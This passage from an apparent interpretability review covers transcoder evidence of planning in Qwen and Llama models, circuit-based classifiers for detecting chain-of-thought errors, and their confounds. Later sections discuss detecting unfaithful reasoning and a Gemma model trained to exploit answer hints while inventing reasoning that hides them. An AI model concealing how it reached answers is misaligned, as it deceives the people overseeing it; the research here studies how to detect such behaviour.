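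The paper therefore sets two conditions. The model's representation of a later word must cause it to write that word ("forward planning") and also to write a context that leads up to it ("backward planning"). For instance, a model might represent "Austin" when it reads "The capital of Texas", but it doesn't need this representation to write "is" next.

To test the objection, the researchers asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal. A small neural-network probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which of four animals Llama-3-8B would choose, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 at nearly every layer. They then replaced that token's activations at all layers with those from a prompt that had led to another animal. In every model tested, the model switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal didn't change at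 all. The information the probe read at that position therefore did not decide the animal, but the model could still have taken the choice from the other tokens in the prompt, which were unchanged.

Transcoder circuits gave evidence of planning on simpler tasks. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". In the graphs for Qwen3-14B, features for "accountant" activate features for saying "an". Setting such planning features to zero where the models had succeeded made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five where the models had failed made it more likely. Multiplying random features did not help. Both changes to the planning features had almost no effect when the answer was "a", which is the more common article and may not require planning.

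To check whether "accountant" features promote "an" directly, the researchers repeated the test with all other features frozen. The effects were much smaller, so most of the influence must pass through features in between. A probe for "accountant" would not have revealed these steps, and each new task would need a new probe.

Success depended on the model's size. The second task has prompts such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model must write "is" because one dog remains.

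| Qwen3 model | Writes "an" when needed | Writes "is" when needed | Planning features active when "an" is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Never | Fails | Seldom |
| 4B | Sometimes | Slightly less often than chance | Far fewer when it fails |
| 8B | More often than 4B | Always | Far fewer when it fails |
| 14B | More than 80% of the time | Always | Many, whether or not it succeeds |

The small models can do the subtraction, but they don't use the result early enough to choose "is". They write "are" and then the correct number, as in "there are 1 dog". The trend doesn't extend to every kind of agreement. In Spanish, no model chose "la" correctly more than 60% of the time, and the researchers found few planning features to intervene on.

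Writing a rhyming couplet requires a plan that covers a whole line. Qwen3-14B rhymed about 60% of the time, and its graphs showed rhyme features at the end of the first line that influenced the last word of the second. Suppressing these features and amplifying those for another rhyme made the 8B and 14B models switch to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which meets the condition for forward planning. There was little evidence of backward planning, because the words leading up to the new rhyme made it no more likely than the original words did. An earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found both forward and backward planning, with a feature for "rabbit" that influenced the rest of the line as well as its last word.

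## Classifiers trained on attribution graphs

Thousands of attribution graphs are too many to read one by one, so Palit and colleagues reduced theirs to statistics about shape, which they used to predict a probe's accuracy. A classifier can also use similar statistics about the circuit, instead of the activations, to check the model's work. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV). It checks for mistakes in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before its answer.

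### From a reasoning step to a few dozen numbers

Zhao and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct evaluate Boolean expressions, do arithmetic with single-digit numbers, and solve school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. They split each solution into steps and used a larger Llama model to label each step as right or wrong. For the Boolean and arithmetic tasks, they also used a program to check the value of the remaining expression, and kept only the steps where the two labels matched. They discarded everything after the first mistake in a solution, because it is unclear whether a valid calculation with a wrong number counts as correct.

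They trained a transcoder for each of the model's 32 MLP blocks, with 131,072 features per layer and 128 active on each token. For each step, they built and pruned an attribution graph at the step's last token, then computed three groups of numbers:

- overall figures, such as how many features survive pruning, the probability of the likeliest next token and the entropy of the model's prediction
- the activations and influence of the surviving features, and how many there are in each layer
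- the shape of the graph, such as its density, whether a few nodes act as hubs, and the shortest path from the prompt to the output

A classifier made of boosted decision trees then predicts from these numbers whether the step is wrong.

### How well the classifier detects errors

The table gives the AUROC on each task. The first row gives the score of the best method that uses only the model's output probabilities or logits. The probes use the step's average activation at the layer that worked best on validation data.

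| | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps that are wrong | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| Best output-based score | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| Linear probe | 0.529 | 0.542 | 0.559 |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 0.536 | 0.544 | 0.560 |
| CRV | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |
| Logistic regression on CRV's graph statistics | 0.764 | 0.895 | 0.738 |

CRV beats every baseline on all three tasks. A linear classifier does about as well with the same inputs (last row), so the advantage comes from the graph statistics rather than the decision trees.

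Even on arithmetic, CRV would raise many false alarms because errors are rare. To catch 95% of the errors, it has to flag 37% of the correct steps as well. In 1,000 steps with 12 errors, it would catch about 11 errors and raise 366 false alarms. On the other two tasks, it would flag about 80% of the correct steps.

The probes did so badly that they may not be a fair comparison. On two of the three tasks, they did best on the token embeddings, before the model has computed anything. The Boolean training set contained only about 200 errors, while a linear probe on this model has 4,096 weights to fit. CRV has only a few dozen inputs. Two of them, the top token's probability and the entropy, are scores based on the model's output, which the probes did not receive. Probes in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* did much better, though on a different model and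 task. A stronger test would give the probe the same output scores and reduce the activations to a similar number of inputs.

The graph's shape also contributes less than the paper's emphasis on "structural fingerprints" suggests. On arithmetic, removing the shape statistics lowered the AUROC from 0.925 to 0.909, compared with 0.896 for removing the overall figures and 0.883 for removing the features' activations and influence. A classifier might therefore do nearly as well with the transcoder's activations alone, which don't require a graph, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

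### A faulty step or a hard one

CRV could detect errors without detecting anything faulty in the computation. A model makes more mistakes on long and difficult problems, and these also change the graph. Density, for example, is the number of edges divided by the number of possible edges:

density = |E| / (|V|(|V| − 1))

If every node keeps about three edges, the graph's density is about 3 / (|V| − 1). A graph with 101 nodes then has a density of 0.03, and one with 201 nodes has 0.015. A longer prompt that leaves twice as many nodes after pruning would therefore roughly halve the density, even if the model processed each part in the same way.

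The type of step could also affect the result. For GSM8K, Zhao and colleagues told the judge to count accurate restatements and introductory phrases as correct. If half of the correct steps were of this kind and every error occurred in a calculation, a classifier that only recognised calculations would have an AUROC of 0.75, higher than CRV's on GSM8K. But a probe on the average embedding should also have been able to recognise these steps, so either they explain little of the result or the probe was badly fitted.

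The paper includes one direct control for difficulty. On arithmetic, the model's final answers were right 87% of the time with five operators and 53% with ten, so a classifier trained on all the problems could improve its predictions by estimating the number of operators. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured performance separately for five, seven and ten operators, and CRV kept its advantage each time. The number of operators therefore can't fully explain that advantage. But steps within a ten-operator problem differ in length, position and the size of the numbers, and the paper reports no classifier trained on those features alone.

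Another of their experiments bears on difficulty, although they ran it to choose a token position. They built the graphs at the last token before each step, when the model had not yet written the error:

| AUROC | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph from before the step | 0.687 | 0.860 | 0.703 |
| Graph from the end of the step | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |

On GSM8K, a graph taken after the model had written the step added no information to one taken before. The classifier must therefore be using something that was present before the step was written, which could be a wrong plan or just the difficulty of what comes next. On the other tasks, the later graph does add information. But it traces how the model computed the token that follows the step, so it may show the effects of a mistake the model has just written instead of the computation that caused the mistake.

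Researchers could separate these explanations by sampling the next step several times from the same partial solution and comparing the correct attempts with the incorrect ones, so that difficulty, topic and the preceding text are identical. Text-only baselines would also help. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes them in a test of detecting hallucinated answers. Its classifiers, trained on graphs of correlations between neurons, beat classifiers trained on simple word vectors in all three models.

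Length is an even bigger concern in *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which applied the method to single lines of code written by Gemma 2 2B. The AUROC was 0.80 for Python, 0.68 for Java and 0.72 for C++, and all the baselines were below 0.6. As Python programs grew from 10 to 30 lines, the AUROC rose from about 0.80 to nearly 0.92. *CodeCircuit* attributes the rise to richer internal activations. But longer programs also contain lines at more varied positions, which could also explain the rise if errors are more common at some positions than at others. *CodeCircuit* did not compare the method with a trained probe.

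### Whether errors look the same across tasks

If CRV had found a general sign of faulty reasoning, a classifier trained on one task should work on another. Mostly it did not:

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |

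The classifiers transfer somewhat between Boolean expressions and arithmetic, which share a format of nested brackets. Between Boolean expressions and GSM8K, they do worse than guessing, whichever task they were trained on. Zhao and colleagues conclude that each kind of reasoning fails in its own way. The results fit that conclusion, but they would look much the same if the classifiers had learned what a hard step looks like in each dataset. The classifier trained on all three tasks doesn't show which explanation is right, because it could recognise the task and apply a separate rule to each. Transfer between programming languages was also weak in work by He and colleagues, with AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.62.

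Zhao and colleagues also plotted the GSM8K statistics in two dimensions. The errors fell within the region covered by correct steps. Part of that region contained only correct steps, and the researchers call this part a "zone of computational integrity". But there are about 14 times as many correct steps as errors, so the correct steps would spread further even if both came from the same distribution.

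Other studies give mixed evidence on how distinctive errors are. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3 8B answer questions from retrieved documents, and compared graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers on each of three datasets. The graphs for correct answers had longer paths, more connections and less concentration on a single node. The amount of retrieved text was fixed, so it can't explain the difference, but the questions the model got right were probably also easier. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 57 failures in following instructions, coding and mathematics, and found that no single structural measure separated them cleanly into groups. This study compared failures with each other, so it doesn't contradict a difference between failures and successes, but it suggests that diagnosing an error from the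 shape of its graph would be difficult.

### Correcting an error by changing one feature

Zhao and colleagues' best evidence that CRV can point to the cause of an error comes from two arithmetic problems. In one, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 7 by 14 too early. CRV flagged the step, and the researchers used the statistics that mattered most to the classifier to find a very active multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set that feature to zero and let the model continue from just before the mistake, the model added 7 to 14 and reached the right answer, 147.

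In the second problem, −(5 + (4 × 9)), the model subtracted 41 from −1 and answered −42. Amplifying a multiplication feature made it multiply 41 by −1 instead, which gave −41.

Unlike the classifier's accuracy, these interventions show that the features can change the answer. They are weaker evidence that the features explain the errors. A feature in the last layer can affect the next token only through the output logits, so setting it to zero may just have made "Multiply" less likely and left "Add" as the next most likely word. The paper doesn't report a success rate over many errors, a comparison with other features, or whether suppressing the feature would spoil steps where multiplication is correct. He and colleagues corrected a bug in a binary search by suppressing one feature, but that is also a single example.

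### The cost of a graph for every step

A linear probe takes almost no extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe adds one dot product of 4,096 numbers. CRV has to trace the edges into as many as 4,096 features for each step, which takes up to 256 batched backward passes through the model with the batches of 16 that Zhao and colleagues used. They also trained the transcoders on 32 H200 GPUs. They describe the method as "orders of magnitude" more compute-intensive than probes or output scores and recommend it for research, not for monitoring models in use.

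In an independent test, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) used CRV to look for reasoning that does not reflect how the model reached its answer (*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*). CRV ran out of memory on two of the four datasets, even on a GPU with 80 GB. On the other two, it was 68% accurate on general-knowledge questions and 63% on mathematics. A language model that judged only the written reasoning did worse on general knowledge, at 61%, but better on mathematics, at 74%.

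Shen and colleagues reduced the computing resources needed by tracing only a few tokens in each sentence. They choose tokens where the model is uncertain and where substituting another word changes the rest of the sentence or what follows. This cut the number of traced tokens by 62–69% and peak memory by about half. Their classifier was 78% and 77% accurate on the same two datasets. It scores each example by the distance between a representation of the graphs and a representation of the model's activations. Training with labels increases this distance for unfaithful examples, so a large distance is a learned prediction of unfaithfulness, not direct evidence that the model's computation and its written reasoning disagree.

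### An old dictionary on a fine-tuned model

A transcoder can also act as a detector without labelled errors. If fine-tuning adds a new computation, a transcoder trained on the original model should reproduce the fine-tuned model's MLP outputs less well. Singhal and Kumar tested this in *Believe it or Not* (ICML workshop, 2026) on a model with a known hidden behaviour. They used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 3 1B to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions while inventing plausible reasoning for its answers. The model was right 98% of the time with hints and 38% without, and it never mentioned the hints.

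Singhal and Kumar then applied cross-layer transcoders from Gemma Scope 2, which Google had trained on the original model. The reconstruction failures were concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two features, in layers 12 and 15, were active on every tested prompt in the fine-tuned model and on none in the original. They think these features may be part of the mechanism that hides the use of hints.

The method detected that the model had changed but could not isolate the behaviour of interest. The signal specific to hints was about a tenth the size of the total change from fine-tuning, and the CLTs could not distinguish it from harmless changes in format. The two features may also have been responding to the new format, since they were active on every prompt.

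This problem also weakens another of their conclusions. The pattern of reconstruction failures was nearly the same whether the hint was right or wrong (r = 0.971), which they take as proof that the model conceals hints whatever their content. But a large change shared by both conditions would produce the same correlation. Suppose the new format raises the error at four layers by 10, 20, 40 and 30. A right hint adds a further 2, 3, 1 and 4, and a wrong hint adds 4, 1, 3 and 2. The effects of the two hints correlate at −0.6, but the total increases correlate at 0.98.

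A high reconstruction error is hard to interpret on any fine-tuned model. If an early layer changes, later MLP blocks receive unfamiliar inputs, so the CLT may fail there even if those blocks have not changed. The CLT also has no feature for a concept that the model learned during fine-tuning, so the concept becomes part of the error and can't be labeled. Fine-tuning can also make the model use old features in a new way without raising the error much. Reading a hint probably depends partly on attention, which a CLT doesn't model.

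Researchers can avoid some of these problems by training a dictionary on both models. A crosscoder for this purpose, as *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes it, gives each feature one decoder direction for the original model and another for the fine-tuned one, and compares their lengths:

R = ‖d_original‖ / (‖d_original‖ + ‖d_fine-tuned‖)

A value near 0.5 means that both models share the feature, and a value near 0 means that it belongs to the fine-tuned model.

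Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, instead keep the original MLP block and train a small transcoder to supply only what fine-tuning changed:

MLP_fine-tuned(x) ≈ MLP_original(x) + TC(x)

They applied this to a 7-billion-parameter model that had been fine-tuned to reason at length. Only about 9% of the features were obviously connected to the new style of reasoning, while about 48% looked like ordinary language features and 37% responded to technical content. But the researchers could trace the model's habit of writing words such as "wait" to about 2.5% of the features. Removing these from the adapter more than halved the length of the responses without lowering accuracy on three of four benchmarks. The researchers already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain, whereas someone searching for a hidden behaviour would still have to work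 out which changed features mattered.
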